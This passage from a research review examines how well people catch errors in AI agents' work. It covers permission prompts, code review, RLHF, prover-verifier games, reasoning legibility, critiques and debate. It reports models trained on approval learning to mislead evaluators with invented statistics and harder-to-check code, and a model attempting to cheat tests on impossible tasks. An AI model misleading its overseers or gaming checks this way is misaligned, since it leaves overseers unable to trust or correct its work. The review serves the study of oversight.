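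The descriptions had the same wording in every group, so a difference in legibility can't explain the result. Having fewer prompts did not make people stricter. Most of the rules told the assistant to ask, and when it did, people approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Selection explains some of this gap, because people who strongly objected to a kind of action could ban it in advance and never see a prompt about it. But the rule-writers blocked less overreach even when the automatic blocks are included. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later than the other participants, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

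### Defects that pass the checks

A permission prompt covers one action, but people often have to judge a finished piece of work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's first solution was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, it failed visibly, with failed checks and a comment that explained the problem. Participants could only submit work that passed the checks, but the instructions warned them that passing did not guarantee a correct solution.

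Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The visible failures have no comparable catch rate, because nobody could hand in the work until the checks passed.

Participants were almost as confident, on average, when they missed the defect as when they fixed it. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect and gave a rating. Asking reviewers how sure they were would therefore have found few of the missed errors.

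Most participants who missed a defect had done some checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, the participant did something beyond the required checks, such as running the code on an example or asking the agent about it. Often, these checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent wrote code to total the charges on a gym member's bill, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

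In 23 tasks, participants made only general checks of this kind. In 35, they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of these they didn't realise what it meant. In another four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. In many of these cases, an activity log would record people running code and asking questions, but wouldn't indicate that they were testing the wrong thing.

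The study provides some evidence about legibility, attention and skill, though it does not isolate any of them. Some defects were much harder to find than others. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, while only one of 12 fixed an error that merged back-to-back classes into a single booking. Participants who rated themselves as more skilled also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but these figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents was not associated with catching more defects.

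The evidence about attention comes mainly from how participants' behavior changed during the session. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had done. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made additional checks about as often as before, but the checks were better targeted, perhaps because the feedback had made them suspicious or they had learned from practice.

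A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, an agent with fewer visible failures will give people fewer reminders to look for silent defects.

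A correction count could mislead in this setting. Suppose participants repaired all 71 visible failures with usable results, as well as the 28 silent defects they caught, for a total of 99 corrections. If the agent then learned to run the checks itself and repair whatever failed, corrections would drop by 72%, from 99 to 28, but participants would still miss 43 defects.

### Shorter text and clearer displays

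Some researchers have proposed making an agent's code easier to judge by giving developers less to read. Developers would review an assertion, a line of code stating something that must be true of a program's result, before or in place of the whole program. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 programmers whether AI-written assertions matched what short functions did. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

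Inattention is unlikely to be the main reason people missed the errors. The researchers kept only people who passed three attention checks, and participants spent more than two minutes on the average question. Experience did not predict accuracy either, so the errors seem to have been hard to see even for experienced participants. The most extreme case was an assertion about the elements that two lists have in common. Although the assertion was short, only 10% of programmers recognised the incorrect version as incorrect, while 92% recognised the correct version as correct.

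Plain-language explanations didn't improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, people judged less accurately than with an exact explanation and felt more confident than with no explanation. Explanations that are easier to read could therefore lower the correction rate by making people feel sure of work they had misjudged.

Programmers also rejected 26% of the correct assertions. At these rates, they would reject about 31% of all assertions if 20% were wrong and 28% if 10% were wrong, so halving the error rate would barely change the number of rejections.

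Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, kept the agent's full record but tried to present it better. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used work by Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web and carries out tasks while the user watches. Its usual display lists the agent's steps, with summaries and screenshots. In the first study, participants found this display wordy and overlooked small errors that changed the answer.

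The second study compared three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. This ranking is tentative because the tasks differed between the kinds of summary. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow, but a reasonable process can still contain a badly executed step.

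For the final study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. They compared this display with the usual one on finished tasks, half of which had wrong answers, and balanced the tasks across the two displays. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to isolating legibility, because only the presentation of the agent's work changed.

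The new display helped people find errors faster. They took 230 seconds on average to correctly reject an answer, down from 271 with the old display. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to be meaningful with 12 participants. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

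The small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer rejections of correct answers. Participants judged 24 wrong answers with each display, and the reported averages imply that they rejected 13 of them (54%) both times. They also rejected two correct answers with the usual display and none with the new one. Total rejections therefore fell from 15 to 13, while the number of missed errors stayed at 11. A team that introduced such a display might see fewer corrections and more confident reviewers and conclude that the agent had become safer.

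One reason may be that the checklist relied on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as complete got a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks added to people's false confidence. The display was more helpful for seeing what the agent claimed to have done than for checking whether it was true. Participants could also use the web freely, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. People would probably repeat the agent's task less often in everyday work.

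### Noticing an error without correcting it

In Dong and colleagues' study of teaching videos, the 12 experts received 26 AI scores that the researchers had altered by at least two points on a five-point scale. The researchers warned them that the AI system could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. If a clear disagreement counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors. They also objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

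The experts revised their own ratings far less selectively, in 21% of cases where the AI score was a planted error and 17% of cases where it was correct. Because these rates are so close, the revision rate would be a poor indicator of how often the AI system was wrong, and the experts' disagreements would be a much better one.

The experiment doesn't show whether experts missed errors because they weren't paying attention or because the scores were hard to judge. It provides less evidence about the role of subject knowledge, because the researchers excluded errors that experts could not verify from the video alone. Knowledge did matter elsewhere in the study. All 12 experts initially accepted a video that put DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division, a mistake the AI system spotted. One expert commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge the video.

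People also cannot always correct the errors they notice. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six cases, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was using an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

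In some teams, people find errors and leave the repairs to agents. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced the errors in three real experiments in which a person worked with a team of agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the lower-level agents introduced, often by noticing in plots that the results made no scientific sense, but made only one repair across all three experiments. A count of human repairs would therefore have missed nearly all the errors the person caught. The detection rates also depend on more than the person's ability, because other agents may have dealt with some errors first.

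A person who stops an agent for one reason can happen to prevent a different error. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested whether people and web agents fell for deceptive designs, such as hidden terms or manipulative default settings. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the design when they supervised an agent, partly because they often ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not reading the terms and conditions to the end.

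An interruption log would count these cases as successful corrections, even if the person never saw the trap. Supervising the agent also narrowed people's attention to the path it had chosen, so they noticed less of the rest of the page. If the agent learned to behave as people expected but still fell for the same traps, people would have less reason to stop it. Interruptions could then fall while more of the traps succeeded.

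## Does training on human approval make mistakes harder to see?

An AI system's errors can become harder to catch even if its overseers remain as careful and skilled as before. One possible cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. When people approve a wrong answer because it looks right, RLHF rewards the model as if it were correct.

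### How approval shapes errors

In RLHF, people rate or compare a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict these judgments, then adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher. Errors that people notice lower the score, so training makes them rarer. But training can replace them with errors that people don't notice, which then become more common because they don't lower the score.

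Suppose a model's answers are correct 30% of the time, obviously wrong 50% of the time and convincingly wrong 20% of the time. People approve 90% of the correct answers, 20% of the obviously wrong ones and 80% of the convincingly wrong ones. A developer then trains the model to reproduce the mix of answers that people approved. Correct answers rise to 51%, obvious errors fall to 19% and convincing errors rise to 30%. People now reject 26% of answers instead of 47%, but wrong answers that people approve rise from 26% to 28% of all answers.

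The model in this example has improved, since it is right much more often. If training continued in the same way, correct answers would eventually replace the convincing errors, because people approve correct answers slightly more often. But this works only for questions the model can answer correctly. On other questions, a convincing wrong answer is the best way to win approval. And if people approve convincing errors as often as correct answers, training on their approval does not favour the correct ones.

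### A test with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this idea with human evaluators. It used two models of about seven billion parameters each, small by current standards. One, based on Meta's Llama 2, answered questions about long passages. The other, based on DeepSeek-Coder, wrote Python programs to solve puzzles. Both tasks had a way to check whether an answer was correct.

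For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but most people would have needed about 15 minutes to read its roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Ten computer science or electronic engineering students evaluated the programs, with ten minutes for each evaluation, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

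The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One was task-specific and imitated people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments. The other was general and learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two AI models.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest of the available tests. This crude reward matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched each other (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63).

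RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts considerably.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two-test reward | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

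Rejections therefore fell by 6 to 14 percentage points with almost no improvement in the work. The catch rate fell from 59% to 35% with the task-specific reward, from 53% to 30% with the general one, and from 70% to 52% for programs. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than if they had tossed a coin.

For the acceptance figures, Wen and colleagues counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This rules out the explanation that training had fixed the answers whose errors were easy to spot and left only the harder ones. The model's wrong answers to the same questions became more convincing after training.

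### Effort and readability

Reduced effort does not seem to explain why the evaluators missed more errors. They spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. On the questions, they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, so the time spent could not show whether their effort had changed. The programming result suggests that the output was harder to judge after RLHF. The feedback loop that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe begins with tired overseers, but training on approval could have a similar effect even when overseers are trying.

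The programs became less readable after RLHF. Incorrect ones were split into fewer helper functions and had more complex branches and loops. In one case, the program written before RLHF was wrong, but its clear structure let evaluators find the mistake in a single function. The program written after RLHF had complicated nested loops and conditions, so evaluators relied on tests instead. It passed every test they wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

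Incorrect programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After RLHF, incorrect programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, although the model had never seen them. These programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as code that could read past the end of a list.

The arguments about the passages changed differently. Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more persuasive. In one case, the model made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. These arguments may have been easier to read, but they were less legible in the sense that matters for oversight, because readers were worse at judging whether they were right.

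Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people evaluate 160 of the questions. The models gave more correct outputs, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose far less than under the approval-based rewards. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the larger rise, since reinforcement learning alone did not have the same effect. But human approval rose only slightly or fell. A manager judging the models by rejection rate would have preferred the ones trained on approval, which had barely improved, to the ones that were correct more often.

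### Did the experiment give the models a fair chance?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute how much this result reveals about ordinary RLHF. They found that the training code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens. According to an assessment by GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given any of the passage, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded plausible.

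When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time and its accuracy was around 50%, the same as guessing between two options. They then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Training with the general reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened or withheld the passages again, it did little better than guessing after training, so most of the improvement came from access to the full passage.

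Wen and colleagues defended the missing passage as realistic in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, an earlier version of the critique. They argued that people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long text either, that developers often shorten texts during training, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper did not mention these choices, which they regard as bugs.

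The critique narrows the original finding. Training on approval can make a model much more accurate if the reward carries information about correctness and the model can find the right answer, but if neither is true, it can make the model's wrong answers more convincing. Evaluators are closer to the second case whenever work is too long or difficult for them to check, which probably happens more often as AI systems take on harder tasks.

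Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations. Their improved model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody measured whether those errors were harder to spot than the earlier ones. The correction rate would probably have fallen mainly because the model had improved, but the catch rate could have fallen too.

They also re-ran only one of the three settings. In the code for the programming setting, they found that training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged denser code. This could explain why the programs became less readable, but it is less clear why it would lead incorrect programs to pass the evaluators' simple tests. A reward for passing two simple tests would be expected to have that effect.

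In their critique, Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. But they doubt that Wen and colleagues measured how strong the effect is when developers use paid annotators and a sound training set-up. The size of the models adds to the uncertainty, since a more capable model would find more right answers but might also make its wrong ones more convincing.

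*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some support from a different kind of test. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a large increase. But on the Marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Such language could make errors harder to notice, although its frequency doesn't measure how many errors people miss.

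### Training for correct answers alone

Rewarding correct answers instead of approval removes the incentive to persuade, but it can still make work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, OpenAI researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems and rewarded it only for the correct answer. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, many solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

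Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They became slower and less accurate as training went on, especially on problems the model could not solve reliably. The reward depended only on the final answer, so clear explanations earned no extra reward.

This kind of illegibility may affect corrections differently than persuasive errors do. People who cannot follow a correct solution may reject it, which would raise the correction rate, or accept it on trust. The study reports only the contractors' overall accuracy, so we can't tell which they did more often. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people often said they were unsure after reading the unconvincing arguments of the model trained on correct answers.

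The OpenAI researchers tried to restore legibility with a training game between two models. They first trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model, the prover, then wrote solutions in either a helpful or a "sneaky" role. It was rewarded most for solutions that convinced the verifier and were correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky one. The researchers then trained a new verifier on a mixture that included these solutions, so that it could learn from the errors that had fooled the previous one, and repeated the process.

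Over several rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool, and the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, the contractors could judge these solutions about as well as those the model wrote before training, and the model solved more problems than it had then. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports that the model's accuracy was still lower than that of the model trained only for correct answers, at about 60% compared with 80%.

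The game worked only when the verifier was weaker than the prover, but not too weak. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. Training became unstable when the verifier had a tenth of that, and a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to follow. The researchers acknowledge that different training settings might have changed these results.

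They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is close to ordinary RLHF with an AI model as the judge. Against weaker verifiers, the prover eventually produced correct solutions less than 20% of the time, because it had found wrong solutions that scored well. Repeated rounds made the verifiers more robust, but a pilot study, which the researchers warn had design flaws, found no significant change in how well people could judge the solutions.

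The game also requires known answers, which the researchers had because they used school maths. Overseers most need legible work when nobody knows the correct answer. Training on problems with known answers might teach a model to explain other work clearly too, but the study tested only school maths.

### A separate model for explanations

The OpenAI researchers suggested avoiding this loss of accuracy, the legibility tax, by having a separate model rewrite the solutions. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* tests this idea by first training a solver to give correct answers, then leaving it unchanged while training a translator to rewrite its solutions.

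On a test of 1,024 school maths problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator got 56.9% right. Their answers matched in 99.8% of cases. A model trained with an ordinary prover-verifier game got only 22.3% right. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of separating solving from translating, because the ordinary model did not reason through the problem before writing its solution, which could also have lowered its accuracy.

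The translated solutions generally became shorter and better organised, but the researchers did not test whether people could judge them more accurately or catch errors more easily. They showed that a translator can preserve a solver's answers, but the translation may not describe how the solver reached them. A translator that preserves a wrong answer could write a tidy argument for it, much as the question-answering model did after RLHF.

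### Does written reasoning stay readable?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of mistakes. Developers often train these models with verifiable rewards, such as a reward for a correct final answer, which do not directly score how the reasoning is written. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies whether the reasoning then drifts away from ordinary human language. In one of its examples, a small model trained on maths problems confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

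They found more drift under this training than when models learned by imitating worked examples, at least on tasks that required the model to do something new. When a model could already do what the task needed, training could simply make it do so more often. Separate training runs also drifted in different ways, even with the same starting model and data. One model might therefore be unable to follow another's reasoning, which could make AI systems less effective as monitors.

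Sullivan and Koller also prove three results about how far a model's output drifts from human writing. They measure this drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Drift has no upper limit when the model is rewarded only for correct answers, but it has one when the model learns by imitation. Capping drift at any level lowers the highest reward the model could achieve.

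This last result does not prove that more accurate models must become harder to read, because the measure covers answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people get a question right 60% of the time and otherwise all give the same wrong answer. As a model's chance of giving that wrong answer falls from 1% to 0.01%, the divergence between its answers and people's rises from about 1.2 to 3.0. The divergence rises without limit as that chance approaches zero, even if the model reasons in plain English.

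Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that it still matters for problems that people struggle to solve. If typical human reasoning leads to the wrong answer, a model that gives the right one must either reason differently or use the same words to mean something else. But different reasoning can still be readable, as a new proof can be to other mathematicians. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much legibility a model loses for a given gain in accuracy.

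There is some evidence that larger models perform worse when their reasoning is made more legible. Sullivan and Koller describe DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. A penalty for mixing languages improved readability but reduced performance. In a 2025 study they cite, Jose found illegible passages within otherwise valid reasoning by leading models. Removing these passages made the models perform considerably worse, which suggests that they helped the models even though people could not follow them. Evaluators at the research organisation METR also found strings of disconnected phrases in GPT-5's reasoning.

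Reasoning can stay orderly during reinforcement learning. *R³* (2026) describes a model that reasons about what a robot should do. Its developers first trained it to use a clean, fixed format and then applied reinforcement learning. In the 30 scenes they examined, the reasoning kept its format and included more explicit planning than before. The comparison was small and qualitative, but it suggests that training a model to write clearly first may help.

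People may be unable to check a model's reasoning even when it is neatly formatted. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers define legibility inconsistently, with some asking people whether they can follow the text and others asking an AI judge. Reasoning can also look coherent from one step to the next while leaving out something that only a stronger model could supply. Readers can tell when garbled text has confused them, but they may not notice a missing step in a fluent explanation, so they may be more likely to accept a wrong answer that it supports.

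### Errors in automated research

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that training AI agents to do safety research using human approval would concentrate their errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This could happen even if no agent were trying to deceive anyone. The paper does not test the argument with an experiment.

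Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear standards, while others, such as deciding how much a test of a model's honesty reveals about its behaviour in real use, depend on judgement. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about judgement tasks that people systematically get wrong. An agent trained to please reviewers on these tasks would learn their mistakes along with their good judgements, and reviewers prone to the same mistakes would then approve its work.

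They give other reasons why agents' errors may be harder to catch than human researchers' errors. An agent might make a mistake that no person would think to look for, such as choosing a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce more work than people can review carefully, and some of it may rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

Studies may also be more likely to share the same errors, because many agents share the same training. Suppose ten studies each seem to show that a new AI system is safe, but all rely on the same false assumption. Reviewers who miss the problem could approve all ten without correction, and the ten approvals would provide little more assurance than one. In most fields, later work would eventually expose the mistake, but in safety research, developers might release a dangerous system before that happens.

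The argument is strongest for tasks on which reviewers' approval is the main training signal. Both the argument and the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe are weaker where training also uses other evidence, such as whether code runs. Human researchers also write for reviewers' approval, so agents' errors would be harder to catch than theirs only if training made agents do this more than human researchers do.

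The failures of current models that Bowkis and colleagues cite don't settle whether training on human approval makes mistakes harder to see, because evaluators detected these failures. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. Bowkis and colleagues say that many errors of this kind are still relatively easy to catch.

One proposed test uses tasks that experts can judge reliably but non-experts cannot. Researchers could train one agent on non-experts' approval and another on experts' verdicts, then have new non-experts review both agents' work. If training on approval makes mistakes harder to see, these reviewers should miss a larger share of the errors made by the agent trained on non-experts' approval, even when they spend the same amount of time checking each agent's work.

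## Can AI assistance help people catch what they now miss?

Whether a person can follow a piece of work depends partly on their tools, which can include another AI system. Scalable oversight covers methods for helping people judge AI work that they could not judge well unaided. Researchers have tested several of these methods on people, including having a model write critiques of the work, having two models debate it before a human judge, and having a model review code alongside human reviewers. All of these rely on the help being easier to check than the work itself. A developer might never find a bug in 300 lines of code but could confirm it in a minute once a model has pointed to the right line.

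### Critiques of summaries and code

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, tested critiques written by a model. Paid labellers read summaries that covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and listed every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques. To create known errors, the researchers asked people to write misleading summaries, usually with one hard-to-detect flaw.

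Labellers found the intended flaw in misleading summaries 45% of the time with AI assistance and 27% without it. The summaries' writers judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid and 73% of the unaided ones, so the share of false alarms hardly changed. But assisted labellers wrote more critiques. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

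Labellers also judged summaries written by the same model that wrote the critiques. They criticised 54% of these summaries without help and 78% with it, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The correction rate rose by 44%, although the model had not changed. This was probably good news overall, because most of the added critiques of the misleading summaries were valid, but the largest increase was in criticisms of minor flaws.

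Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the idea to code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT-written programs and recorded what each bug was. The researchers trained a critic, CriticGPT, on many of these programs and kept others for testing. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program. Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these contractors did.

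Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than those who worked alone, and raters preferred the assisted reviews in 60% of comparisons. The assisted contractors caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself, and their main contribution was to remove some of its false alarms. They reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT, but more than unaided contractors.

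McAleese and colleagues also examined ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem in such an answer, people who read its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor rated these answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, which may have been worse to begin with. About three quarters of the critiques did not persuade people that the answer had a serious flaw.

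The critiques gave contractors no significant help with difficult competition problems, where they had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs worked without running either. The researchers had sampled many programs to find convincing pairs, but the critic had only one attempt at each. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this imbalance explains the failure. If so, AI assistance could fail to keep up wherever developers spend far more computing power on producing work than on checking it.

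### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with people answering two-choice questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and software marked the quotes that matched the text. For comparison, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

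Judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with the single adviser and 88% with a debate. A judge who rejected the right answer necessarily accepted the wrong one, so false alarms are not counted separately. Debate cut the error rate from 40% to 12%. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

In tests, AI judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when a single adviser was more persuasive. Debate might therefore offset some of the harm from training that makes wrong answers more convincing, because an equally persuasive opponent can challenge them.

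These debaters' only advantage over the judges was access to the story. Judges may find it harder to follow a debate about reasoning that is beyond them. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the verified quotes, because without them a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right.

### Newer experiments and a harder comparison

More recent experiments have tested debate on people who already hold opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but fell slightly with a single adviser, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people whose views matched the scientific consensus, accuracy with the single adviser fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. The single adviser also tended to make people more confident, whether or not they were right.

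*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a larger gain in accuracy for human judges, from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Their accuracy on related subtopics also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Weaker AI judges did not benefit from the debates, which is a reason for caution about replacing human judges with a cheaper model.

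The most important change since 2024 is the baseline researchers compare these methods with. The earlier baseline, an adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time, is easy to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) instead compared assistance with "open consultancy", in which a person discusses the question with the model being evaluated. In two studies, the assisted groups did no better overall. Its authors knew of no published test in which such a method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

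This result shows how hard it is to improve on an accurate model, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well people catch errors. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. A person who accepts all its answers will also be right 90% of the time but will catch no errors. Another person who catches half the errors but wrongly rejects 6% of the correct answers will be right 89.6% of the time. Assistance could turn the first person into the second without improving accuracy, so experiments need to report missed errors and false corrections separately.

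As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a frontier lab using such scalable oversight protocols in production. AI code review is much more common. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025).

### Expert developers with an AI review

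*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI review helps experienced developers. The 29 participants, who averaged 11 years of programming experience, reviewed small programs in which the researchers had planted 48 issues, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors. In a third of the 72 reviews, developers worked alone. In another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4). In the rest, they started from a review that the researchers had written themselves but presented as automatic, and that listed every planted issue.

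Developers found a median of 50% of the planted issues whether they worked alone or started from ChatGPT's review. ChatGPT's review already listed 42% on average, so the developers who used it added very little. If they had found half the issues themselves and then added the ones ChatGPT caught, they might have found around 70%, assuming developers and ChatGPT missed issues independently.

ChatGPT's review did increase the number of issues that developers reported, from 7.7 to 11.8 per program. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and the planted issues averaged 2.2 while ChatGPT's additional ones averaged 1.6. ChatGPT also missed some serious issues, including code that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. Developers caught no more of the planted issues, even though a count of their corrections would have risen by about half, so a rise in corrections is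 not always an improvement.

The likely reason is that ChatGPT's review directed developers' attention. They kept about seven of its nine comments and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. Together, the unaided developers' reviews covered 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those that started from ChatGPT's. In effect, developers took on some of ChatGPT's blind spots. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the AI review only after they have finished their own.

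Developers who received the complete list usually reported every planted issue, so a better AI reviewer would probably have raised the catch rate. But they took 57 minutes on average, compared with 42 for those who worked alone, though this difference was not statistically significant. The sample was also too small to rule out an effect of ChatGPT's review on the catch rate. The review's estimated effect on the odds of finding a planted issue was almost zero, but the margin of error ran from roughly halving the odds to doubling them.

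### Which bugs do current review agents miss?

AI reviewers have improved a great deal since GPT-4. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 bugs from 98 public projects. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the code was merged, and people found the other half later. Each AI reviewer was given the original pull request without being told that it contained a bug, and passed if one of its five most important comments identified the bug.

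The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, caught 47.7%. Claude Opus 5 did better on the bugs that human reviewers had caught (79.6%) than on those they had missed (64.2%), which suggests that some bugs are hard for both people and AI reviewers.

The agents caught fewer bugs in large pull requests and in those that mixed several kinds of change. They were also worse at finding usability problems and less severe bugs. If a bug was visible in the changed lines, the odds of catching it were 2.6 times as high as when the reviewer needed other files, knowledge of the project or a test run. Performance dropped by as much as 25.5% on 800 further bugs from two large private company codebases. Only 23% of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public projects.

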